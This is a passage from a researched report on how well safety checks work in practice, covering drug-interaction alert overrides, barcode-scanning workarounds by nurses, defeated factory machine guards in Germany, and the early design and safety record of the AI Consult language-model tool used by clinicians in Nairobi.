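A correct warning prevents an error only if the person who receives it acts on it. Researchers have measured how often people do so most thoroughly for drug-interaction alerts, which appear when a doctor orders a drug that could react badly with another the patient is taking. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of these alerts and estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

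### What an override rate measures

Overriding an alert is often the right decision. The doctor may know that the patient has taken the two drugs that triggered the alert for years without trouble, or may already have lowered the dose. The 2020 review *Appropriateness of overridden alerts in computerized physician order entry* found that clinicians were often right to override alerts about duplicate drugs, allergies and drugs outside the approved list.

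Heeding is the share of correct alerts that people act on. To calculate it from an override rate, someone has to judge which overrides were mistakes. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Suppose clinicians override 80 of every 100 alerts, and the 20 they follow are all correct. The last column of the table uses the 80% coverage and 90% detection from the earlier example of nurses and scanners.

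| Overrides that were mistakes | Correct alerts ignored | Heeding | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | About 3 | 89% | 64% |
| 30% | 24 | 45% | 33% |
| 90% | 72 | 22% | 16% |

A hospital therefore can't tell from its doctors' 80% override rate alone whether the check stops most errors or hardly any. Differences in the alerts and in how strictly reviewers judged probably explain some of the spread between studies.

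The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are not much help. A common one is "will monitor", meaning the doctor will prescribe both drugs and watch for a reaction. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) cites a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases.

The share of alerts counted as accepted depends on the method. Some researchers count clicks inside the alert window, while others look in the patient's chart for a later change. If a doctor dismisses a warning about warfarin, a blood thinner, and then reduces the dose a minute later, the first method counts an override and the second counts an acceptance. In three studies that used both methods, Hussain and colleagues found acceptance rates of 18%, 26% and 40% from clicks, and 47%, 41% and 66% from charts. The chart method errs in the opposite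 direction by including changes the doctor would have made without the alert, and only a comparison group can correct for that.

### Effects on patients

Few controlled studies have tested drug interaction alerts, and they have not clearly shown that the alerts reduce harm. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight studies covering 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians prescribed as intended, though the plausible range ran from almost no effect to a fourfold increase. The odds of the harmful interactions that the alerts targeted were 14% lower, but the range ran from 44% lower to 34% higher. Deaths were too rare to compare usefully, at 0.14% of patients with alerts and 0.07% without.

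*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is more favourable. It covers many kinds of alerts, and 58 of its 69 studies reported better prescribing. Eleven measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. Most of the 69 studies only compared prescribing before and after the alerts were introduced, and few of those allowed for seasonal changes. Better prescribing was found in 8 of the 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies, so some of the reported benefit is probably an artefact of weaker study designs.

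The two reviews can both be right if some alerts work but the standard interaction warning mostly doesn't. In that case, a prescribing machine might only have to do better than doctors do without such warnings.

### Defining alert fatigue

Hospitals usually blame low response on alert fatigue, but few researchers have said how to recognise it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one had a working definition, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were appropriate.

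Ray and colleagues propose a stricter test, which nobody has yet validated. Researchers would first measure how often clinicians respond appropriately to an alert, then look for a significant and sustained fall from that baseline after allowing for other causes, such as a busy season.

The definition matters because different problems need different remedies. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which inappropriate overrides were most common for interaction alerts, although doctors overrode some other kinds of alert more often. Tired doctors would probably dismiss all kinds of alert at a similar rate. These doctors were selective and may have misjudged how serious the interactions were. If so, explaining the danger more clearly would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

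The proposed test would miss doctors who ignored an alert from its first day, because their response could not fall any further. One participant in the 2026 interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described something similar, saying that the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". Those alerts may prevent as few errors as alerts that have worn people out.

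Alert fatigue can lead people to switch a check off as well as ignore its alerts, so less work gets checked. Hussain and colleagues describe a 1997 plane crash that investigators attributed partly to controllers having disabled an alarm for low-flying aircraft because it gave so many false warnings.

### Overload or familiarity

One common explanation for why people stop responding to alerts is overload, where clinicians get so many alerts, in such complicated work, that they can't pick out the useful ones. Another is desensitisation, where an alert loses its effect as people get used to seeing it. A hospital should remove unhelpful alerts if the cause is overload, but might do better to change how the alerts look if the cause is desensitisation.

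Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, they received almost 1.3 million reminders about matters such as overdue vaccines, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

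Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they got per visit, but the number of patients they saw made no difference. The typical clinician in the study got about three reminders per visit. A clinician who accepted 20% of three reminders would accept 0.6 per visit. If the relationship is causal, a fourth reminder would cut the acceptance rate to 14% and the number accepted to 0.56, so it would do more harm than good by drawing attention away from the others.

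The link between receiving more reminders and acting on them less often may not be fully causal. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with each other, and those who received more reminders also tended to have sicker patients, whose care leaves less time for routine advice. The researchers adjusted for the number of illnesses, but that captures only part of the difference in how sick the patients were.

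About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% drop in acceptance of reminders. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats. Almost nothing would be lost if software stopped showing a drug alert after the first override, provided it showed the alert again when something relevant changed, such as the patient's kidney function.

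Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation, but their test was weak. Only six new reminders ran long enough to study, and only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a decline. Patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Clinicians who already received thousands of alerts a year may also have been fully desensitised before the new reminders began. Ancker and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

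The evidence on unhelpful alerts also fits probability matching, an idea from psychology that people respond to an alarm about as often as it turns out to be right. The earlier check flagged 180 real errors among 670 alerts, so 27% of the alerts were real. Nurses who followed 27% of them, without being able to tell real alerts from false ones, would fix about 48 errors. With fewer false alarms, 65% of the alerts were real. The same nurses would then follow 65% of them and fix about 117 errors, even though the check detected no more errors than before.

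### A click, a delay or a block

Trials show that making a warning harder to ignore can get more people to act on it, but requiring an extra click achieves little, and blocking the action can hurt patients.

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested whether clinicians were more likely to act on an alert if they had to respond to it. Warfarin is more likely to cause bleeding when a patient also takes an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The trial randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a standard passive alert about the combination or a custom alert that required a response. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the custom alerts and 28% of the passive ones, so requiring a response did not make them more likely to drop it.

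The same team also tried a nearly hard stop for another dangerous pair, warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe the trial of almost 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. For half the clinicians, the software blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". They could override the block by phoning a pharmacist, or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which they did only seven times. The other half worked under the existing policy, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk.

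The block had a large effect. After 57% of the 194 alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the comparison group that would have triggered an alert. This comparison may overstate the effect, since ten minutes is long enough to react to a pop-up but perhaps too short for a pharmacist to notice the order and talk the doctor out of it by phone. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, which is some evidence for the desensitisation that Ancker and colleagues didn't find.

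Four of the 52 patients whose orders set off the block went without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't receive it as protection against infection. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, said none of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months.

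The board had originally doubted whether the trial was ethical, because it was so sure the block would work that it worried about the clinicians who wouldn't get it. Strom and Schinnar say they can't tell whether the benefits outweighed the harms. To find out, they would have needed to review how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. The trial shows that a block changes what doctors order, but not that it makes patients safer.

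Stronger and weaker checks are easier to compare when they guard against orders for the wrong patient. Software can't easily spot these errors, because the order may be sensible for someone else. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, counted them by looking for orders that a clinician placed, quickly cancelled, and then placed again for a different patient. When they asked the clinicians about 223 of these events, 170 were wrong-patient orders. By this measure, staff at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009.

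The researchers then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups and followed 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to type in the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open. The third had no check. Compared with having no check, clicking to confirm reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing reduced them by 40%.

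Neither check can detect whether the wrong patient's record is open. Both interrupt every session, and Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a page on Adelman's research, puts the error rate at 58 per 100,000 orders, so over 99.9% of the interruptions are unnecessary. Typing probably works despite this low precision because it doesn't require people to judge a warning. They have to find out whose record is open to type the patient's initials, whereas they can click "confirm" without reading.

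The trial counted only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves, so it provides less evidence about mistaken orders that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to reach a patient.

Interruptions also take time from everyone whose order was correct. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study in five New York emergency departments, where prescribers had to confirm the patient's identity after a pause of at least 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. Preventing each error took about an hour and a half of doctors' time, though this added only 2.1 minutes per shift. That time is easier to justify if the error would have led to a dangerous injection than if the doctor would have cancelled the order a minute later.

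Restrictions can also fail to prevent errors. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do electronic health records cause patient mixups* describes a trial in which Adelman's team limited half of 3,356 clinicians to one open record and let the rest open up to four. Both groups made wrong-patient errors at similar rates. Many hospitals had suspected that doctors mixed up patients because they had several records open at once.

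Some of the cheapest measures don't need anyone to respond to an alert. Many hospitals used to register newborns under names like Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Johnson, which were easy to confuse. A neonatal unit switched to names based on the mother's, such as Wendysgirl Jackson, and the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered more than 2.5 million orders and found fewer errors when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. Neither study was a randomised trial, and hospitals may be more likely to have photographs of patients who are well enough to pose. But the measures add no alerts, so a hospital risks little by trying them.

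### Fewer and better alerts

Removing unhelpful alerts is the most direct remedy for overload, but the usual evidence for it, a lower override rate, can mislead. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant interaction alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Suppose the pharmacists had been getting 1,000 alerts and overriding 930. If the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without paying any more attention than before. They would still save the time they had spent dismissing the 500 removed alerts.

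A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units measured how many high-risk drug combinations patients actually received. The units took turns switching to software that warned only about combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. High-risk combinations fell by 12% after adjustment for differences between patients. Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* reports that staff also monitored patients better when they couldn't avoid a risky combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the result combines the effect of trimming alerts with the effect of introducing them. The trial is still the best evidence that a short, relevant list of alerts can change the drugs patients get.

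Hospitals find it hard to cut alerts. Hussain and colleagues note that managers worry about safety and face pressure from patient-safety groups. If a hospital turns off an alert and a patient then has the reaction it warned about, it is easy to blame that decision, but much harder to trace the errors that doctors missed because they were dismissing hundreds of other alerts.

A hospital can keep milder alerts but make them less intrusive, as the Nairobi clinics do by reserving red pop-ups for serious cases. Hussain and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which tiering alerts by severity increased compliance, but they found no clear advantage when they compared results across hospitals. They also found no clear advantage for alerts that demanded a reason for an override or offered a shortcut to a safer order. Tiering depends on how well the hospital ranks its alerts, and putting half of them in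 the top tier changes little.

Patient-specific rules make warnings more accurate. For a drug that the kidneys clear, a crude rule triggers a warning on every order, while a better one does so only if blood tests show that the patient's kidneys are working poorly. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, nine of the eleven studies that isolated the effect of alerts based on laboratory results found better prescribing. Most studies in that review had weak designs, but the reasoning is sound, because a rule that uses more facts about the patient can leave out warnings the doctor would rightly dismiss.

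Some developers go further and train software to hide the alerts that each prescriber usually ignores. The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that such systems have proved feasible at single hospitals. If a doctor habitually ignores a warning that matters, however, the software will learn to hide it. Training it instead on overrides that independent reviewers judged appropriate would avoid this, but those judgements are expensive.

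The remaining option is to send the alert to someone else. In the studies that Hussain and colleagues could compare, doctors accepted 38.7% of the advice delivered in pop-ups that interrupted them and 61.6% of the advice delivered in other ways. Most of the alternatives sent the alert to a pharmacist, who decided whether to contact the doctor. This was the only change that appeared to increase acceptance. Pharmacists can discard irrelevant alerts, and a doctor may find it easier to take advice from a colleague than from a pop-up. However, the comparison includes only seven alternative systems, and the pharmacists mainly handled alerts about antibiotics and kidney function, which doctors might have accepted more readily anyway.

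After the ethics board stopped their trial, the Philadelphia hospitals also relied on pharmacists. Penn Medicine said in 2010 that an order for both drugs prompted a call from a pharmacist, who could ask why the patient needed them and help change the prescription. A pharmacist can recognise an urgent case that a fixed rule would block, but the hospital has to pay for the pharmacist's time. The children's hospital in Shanghai limits that cost by sending pharmacists only the severe cases.

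## How workers get around checks

When a doctor dismisses an alert, the software has at least checked the order. Workers can also skip a check or run it on something other than the real work. Researchers call these practices workarounds, which are informal ways of getting a job done that avoid a check or defeat its purpose. Workarounds lower a check's coverage or detection.

### Fifteen workarounds at five hospitals

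Koppel and colleagues compiled the best-known catalogue of workarounds, which lists 15 types. Between 2003 and 2006 they watched nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at five, attended meetings about the scanners, and analysed a month of override records.

In seven of these workarounds, the worker skips a step. A nurse gives a drug without scanning the wristband or the package, or scans the package without reading its label. Hospitals often require a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug, and the second nurse sometimes confirms it without looking.

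Another type of workaround changes the order of the steps. The software prompts nurses to record the dose straight after the scan, but crushing tablets or preparing an infusion takes time, so nurses record drugs as given before the patient has taken them. If the patient then refuses the drug, the record is wrong. Lichtner and Dowding point out in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that scanning can prevent an error only if the nurse finishes it before giving the drug and scans for one patient at a time.

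In the remaining seven types, nurses added a step or carried one out in an unauthorised way. They stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, in supply rooms and on the scanner itself, or wore several on their sleeves. Nurses who needed several tablets for a dose scanned one packet repeatedly, assuming the others were identical. Some left the computer cart in the corridor because it was too big for the room, so they could not see warnings that they had scanned the wrong patient. Others muted the alarms so that patients could sleep.

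A hospital can count skipped scans from its computer records, but a scan of a copied barcode looks like any other. If the records show a wristband scan for 90% of doses, but a third of those scans were of copies at the nursing station, the check could catch a patient mix-up on only 60% of doses. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who found a smudged drug label and copied the label from the ordering system instead. Scanning that copy compares the order with itself, so the software would approve whatever drug the nurse was holding.

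Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 causes. Batteries failed, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Refrigerated drugs were kept a long walk from the cart. A pharmacy would send two 20 mg tablets when the software accepted only the barcode of a 40 mg tablet. On some packages, a sticker reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. Problems with technology and with the way the hospital organised its work contributed to all 15 types of workaround.

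The override records are less precise about the causes. In 24,620 of 31,772 drug overrides, or 77%, the only stated reason was that the code would not scan. That could mean a torn label, a broken scanner or a nurse who had stopped trying. The catalogue is therefore a good guide to what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often each workaround happens or how many errors it causes.

### How often nurses work around the scanner

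Observers in four Dutch hospitals counted workarounds as 272 nurses gave 5,793 doses between 2014 and 2016 (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*). The nurses knew they were being watched, but not exactly what the observers were recording. They used at least one workaround for 3,633 doses, or 62.7%. Departures from procedure, such as not scanning at all, were the most common group, at 36%. Problems with identifying the patient, such as a missing wristband, made up 28%. Another 11% involved the drug scan, including scanning drugs for several patients at once and ignoring alerts.

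These hospitals had used barcode scanning for at least two years, so the workarounds were not just early difficulties with a new system. The Netherlands was not unusual. Mulac and colleagues observed nurses in Norway using the technology, and Patient Safety Solutions summarises their 2021 study as showing that problems with barcode scanning remained rampant. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, lists barriers similar to those Koppel and colleagues reported, including missing or unusable barcodes, inflexible software and distractions on the ward.

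The Dutch team also found that workarounds are associated with medication errors, and described the number of associated errors as large (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*). Some of those errors probably happened because nobody scanned the drug. But a busy evening can make a nurse both skip the scan and pick up the wrong packet, so the association doesn't show how many errors scanning would have prevented.

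### Five wards in London

*Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications*, published in January 2025, follows scanning over a longer period than most studies. It covers 613,868 doses on five wards of a London hospital trust in the 16 months after the trust introduced barcode scanning in 2019. Scanning declined on four of the wards.

| Ward | Share of drugs scanned over the period | Trend |
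|---|---|---|
| Acute medical unit | 5.6% | Fell from about 25% to about 5% |
| Neurology and neurosurgery, no campaign | 7% | Fell from about 25% to about 10% |
| Neurology and neurosurgery, with a campaign | 44.2% | Rose from under 20% to over 55% |
| Urology, busier ward | 45% | Started above 50% and halved |
| Urology, quieter ward | 67% | Started above 50% and halved |

Across the five wards, nurses scanned about a quarter of all drugs. Wristband scanning varied more between wards than drug scanning did, from 4.6% of doses on the acute medical unit to 89% on the quieter urology ward.

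The decline suggests that studies done soon after a hospital introduces scanning may measure the check when it is working best. In San Diego, for example, researchers measured errors three months after scanning began. The COVID-19 pandemic may explain part of the decline in London, because nurses had trouble taking scanners into isolation rooms. It can't explain all of it, since one ward improved over the same period.

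On that ward, a senior staff nurse had started a campaign in July 2019 with the slogan "we scan because we can". The campaign tracked scanning rates, gave nurses regular feedback and recognised those who scanned most. Senior nurses also asked their colleagues about problems with the system and tried to fix them. The other neurology ward gave a similar number of drugs each day, but its nurses scanned only 7% of them.

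The contrast is large, but the campaign took place on one ward whose own staff chose to run it, so its nurses may have been more willing to change than others. The researchers counted scans, not errors. A contest for the highest scanning rate could also reward a nurse for scanning a copied barcode, and the count would not show that the barcode was a copy.

When nurses skipped a scan, the software made them choose a reason from a list. On four wards the most common choice was "barcode unreadable", the first option on the list, which made up 44% to 75% of the reasons given for unscanned drugs. Researchers who watched the nurses saw some of them bypass the prompt without trying to scan. A manager who trusted the records might therefore spend money on better labels when the real problem was a lack of time.

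The researchers also studied the alerts nurses received when the software found a mismatch in a scan. They left out the acute medical unit because its nurses scanned so little. The other four wards produced 586 alerts in September 2020, and 216 of them (37%) changed what the nurse did.

Nurses changed what they were doing after 82% of alerts about the wrong patient's wristband, but after only 27% of alerts about a discontinued or expired order. One likely reason is that a nurse can confirm a wrong wristband by reading the name on it, whereas an order may have expired only because a doctor was slow to renew it.

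Some of the other 63% of alerts involved no error, since the software could issue a warning when a nurse correctly used two 2.5 mg tablets for a 5 mg dose. Some of the 216 changes may not have prevented an error either, because the nurse might have noticed the problem anyway. Still, mismatch alerts seem to prevent some mistakes. At the four hospitals in Koppel's study that supplied override records, nurses apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 such alerts in a year, or nearly four for every 1,000 times they gave a drug or identified a patient.

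### What low coverage does to a check

Barcode scanning could have made very little difference to safety on the acute medical unit, where nurses scanned only 5.6% of doses. Suppose nurses make errors on 500 of every 10,000 doses, and errors are equally common among scanned and unscanned doses. Only 28 of the 500 errors would then involve scanned doses. Even if the software detected all 28 and nurses heeded every alert, scanning would stop only 5.6% of errors.

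With the 90% detection and 70% heeding used in the earlier example, nurses on the acute medical unit would correct about 18 errors, or 3.5% of the total. On the quieter urology ward, with 67% coverage, they would correct about 211, or 42%. Perfect detection on the acute medical unit would add only two corrections, while raising its coverage to the busier urology ward's 45% would add about 124.

But errors may not be spread evenly. If nurses scanned the doses they were least sure of, the check could catch more than 5.6% of errors. There is little sign in the London records that they did, because nurses were no more likely to scan insulin and Parkinson's drugs, which patients need on time, than other drugs. Nurses on the acute medical unit were much less likely to scan liquids than tablets. If mistakes are more common with liquids, which someone has to measure, the check would catch less than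 5.6% of errors.

Coverage also changes the comparison with replacement. On these assumptions, a machine that gave every dose would make fewer errors than the checked nurses if its error rate were below about 4.8% on the acute medical unit, or below 2.9% on the quieter urology ward. A hospital that uses its average scanning rate to decide between checking nurses and replacing them could therefore make the wrong choice for both wards. The acute medical unit might still be harder for a machine, because many of its patients arrive as emergencies.

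### Safety guards in German factories

Factory workers also get around safety equipment, though most of the evidence concerns guards that keep people away from dangerous machinery. Operators who defeat a guard take much of the risk themselves, whereas skipping an error check, as when a nurse skips a scan, puts a patient or a product at risk. The German figures therefore help explain why people defeat safety measures, but they don't show how often factory workers avoid checks for assembly errors.

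Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, asked 940 people, mostly safety inspectors and company safety specialists, about the metalworking industry. On average, respondents estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14.1% of guards and temporarily defeated another 22.7%, or about 37% in total.

A press release from DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, wrongly reported this figure as 37% of machines. The questionnaire asked about guards, and the project's English summary also refers to guards. The two percentages can differ because a machine can have several guards. If 100 machines have two guards each and workers defeat 37% of the guards, the 74 defeated guards could be on as few as 37 machines or as many as 74.

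DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a later survey that did cover machines. Between 2020 and 2022, 839 people responded, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that workers defeated guards on 27.2% of machines: 10% permanently and 17.2% only for certain tasks. The drop from 37% doesn't show improvement, because the two percentages count different things and the later survey covered more industries. Its estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. But 57.3% of respondents thought the problem had become less common over the previous decade, while 18.5% thought it had grown.

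Both surveys collected estimates, and nobody inspected a representative sample of machines. The estimates could be too high, because people who answer a survey about defeated guards may have seen more of them than most. They could also be too low if workers restore the guards before an inspector arrives. In 2006 the companies' own safety specialists estimated that about 32% of guards were defeated, while inspectors estimated 38%. Winfried Kumm, responsible for safety at an Audi plant, said in an interview for the same report that his experience did not support such high rates. His company had reason to play the problem down, though he may have been right about his own plant. According to the later survey, guards are defeated less often in large companies than in small ones.

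Respondents to the later survey most often linked defeated guards with clearing faults (63.3%), followed by setting up the machine (52.1%) and repairing it (51.1%). They could name several tasks. In each of these three, the worker may need to watch the moving parts closely, but the manufacturer may have designed the guard mainly for normal production, when nobody needs to get near those parts.

### What predicts workarounds

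Workload was the strongest predictor of workarounds in the Dutch study. Nurses used a workaround for 45% of doses when they had five patients or fewer each, and for 85% when they had six or more. After van der Veen and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high with the heavier load, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 10.8. The odds were also 3.6 times as high on the evening round as in the early morning.

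Some of the apparent effect of workload may come from differences between the hospitals. Two averaged six or seven patients per nurse and the other two averaged four or five, and each hospital used different scanning software. If the busier hospitals also had the worse software, some of the software's effect would look like an effect of staffing. The London figures fit a link with workload, since the unit that gave the most drugs had the lowest scanning rate. But scanning also halved on the quietest ward, so more staff might not have been enough to keep nurses scanning.

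Nurses with more than two years' experience were about as likely to use workarounds as newer colleagues. Inexperience is therefore unlikely to explain the workarounds, and training aimed at new staff probably wouldn't reduce them much.

Workers are also more likely to get around a check that fits the task poorly. In London, nurses were more likely to scan drugs due on a regular medication round than those due at other times, and they rarely scanned inhalers and ointments. Dutch nurses used more workarounds for drugs not taken by mouth. For example, a nurse may prepare an infusion from a vial with a barcode, but the bag that reaches the patient may not have one. Intensive care units and children's wards use many injections and liquids, so scanning may be hardest where a wrong dose is especially dangerous.

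The German surveys show a similar pattern. In the later one, 45.4% of respondents said that workers often or permanently defeated movable guards, such as a door that must be closed before the machine will run. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in. DGUV suggests that people find these devices less of a hindrance. In the 2006 survey, 43% of the reasons given for defeating guards concerned saving time, pressure to work faster or raising output.

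Workers may also underestimate the danger. Apfeld and colleagues examined 202 cases in which someone had defeated a guard. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. The machines had already been involved in 27 accidents, which suggests that the higher rating was nearer the truth, even though operators know their machines better. Defeating a guard can also endanger colleagues who use the same machine. Only about a third of the operators said they told these colleagues, although inspectors sometimes answered on an operator's behalf.

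Managers can also affect how common workarounds are. In companies where managers tolerated defeated guards, respondents to the later survey estimated that 33% of machines had a defeated guard, compared with 22.9% where managers did not. Respondents reported an accident caused by a defeated guard in 36.8% of the more tolerant companies and 17.9% of the others. However, each respondent judged both the managers and the machines, so someone with a low opinion of a company might have rated both badly. Managers may also learn about a defeated guard only because someone gets hurt.

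The London campaign gives some reason to think that managers do have an effect. Nurses there said that a person looking after several patients could not be expected to repair the hardware and software too. They wanted managers to create a culture in which staff could report problems and expect someone to act. On wards where complaints led to nothing, nurses would have had reason to stop complaining and scanning.

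### When a workaround is the safer choice

Some workarounds protect patients when a check does not fit the situation. Koppel and colleagues mention nurses who gave an urgently needed drug without scanning it, and they question a rule that requires nurses to wake a patient to scan a wristband before giving an intravenous drug. In London, some nurses gave a drug in a different form than the one ordered so that the patient would not miss a dose. Anyone who judged these nurses only by their scanning rates would count good decisions as failures.

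Factory workers sometimes have even less choice. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports that some machines cannot run in certain modes, and some maintenance is impossible, unless someone bypasses a guard. The manufacturer's design then leaves workers to either break the rule or not do the job. *Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, also attributes bypassing to machines that provide no safe way to set them up or clear a fault.

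Skipping a scan can be right in an emergency, but emergencies can't explain why nurses on one London ward skipped 94% of scans. A workaround that helps one patient can also become a habit that endangers later patients. And if nurses quietly cope with a bad scanner, managers may never learn that it needs replacing. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, includes a study of nurses who avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error.

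Making a check harder to avoid is therefore a poor solution if following it is still impractical. Two employees of EUCHNER, a company that sells safety switches, wrote in the 2006 German report that trying to make guards impossible to defeat would be hopeless because operators are too creative. They had a commercial interest in stronger switches, which makes the admission more convincing. They wanted manufacturers to consider everything an operator has to do, including clearing faults, when designing the machine.

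Sometimes a small design change can give workers less reason to defeat a check. Other switch makers writing in the report describe a door that stays locked for a fixed time after the machine finishes, so operators lose seconds on every part even if the machine has already stopped. A sensor that detects when the movement has stopped could unlock the door sooner and keep the operator just as safe.

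Koppel and colleagues apply the same principle to hospitals, arguing that following the policy should, with rare exceptions, be easier than working around it. One group of hospitals in their study replaced the batteries in all its machines after repeated failures. A hospital can also provide an approved way to skip a scan in an emergency and ask for the reason afterwards. It could then use the records to find which parts of the system need repair, if nurses can give the true reason without fear of punishment and have time to do more than pick the first item from a list of reasons.

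## A language model that checks clinicians: the Kenyan studies

AI Consult, the language model that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, has to assess whether the clinician took a full enough history of a coughing child, whether the diagnosis is plausible, and whether the child needs the antibiotic. These questions have no fixed answer to check against, whereas a barcode scanner only checks whether a drug matches the order. A check like AI Consult can catch a mistake in the order itself, which a scanner would miss, but it can also make errors of judgement that a scanner can't.

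Doctors often disagree about such questions too. Korom and colleagues asked pairs of physicians to rate the same visits independently. The pairs' agreement on whether a given part of a visit contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A nurse can check a scanner's wrong-patient alert by reading the wristband, but there may be no equivalent check when AI Consult flags a treatment plan. Anyone measuring its detection rate must therefore first decide whose opinion counts as correct.

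A judgement check can also suggest something harmful. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians used the tool's first version. They found harmful advice in 115 of the tool's responses (7.8%), and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of those cases. In 118 visits, the tool's advice removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes, so it made fewer than two visits safer for each one it made more dangerous. Follow-up reviews found that the bad advice harmed no patients.

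Agweyu and colleagues also report that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. Part of this gap may be an artefact rather than evidence that clinicians judged the advice badly. In most of the cases the reviewers considered serious, the model had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by changing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing the plan.

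Penda's own audit of 100 responses had found none that were unsafe. At a rate of 7.8%, it should have found about eight, and would very rarely have found none by chance. The two groups of reviewers probably judged safety by different standards.

### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about four years and treat patients without a doctor present. The first version of the tool gave advice only when they pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use grew from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024, but that clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Relying on clinicians to request a check is a serious weakness, because a clinician who is confident and wrong will not ask for help.

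The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician fills in one of five fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on, the records system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It also sends instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

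Green means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red produces a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but can close without changing the plan. If the clinician changes the entry, the model checks it again and may return a different colour.

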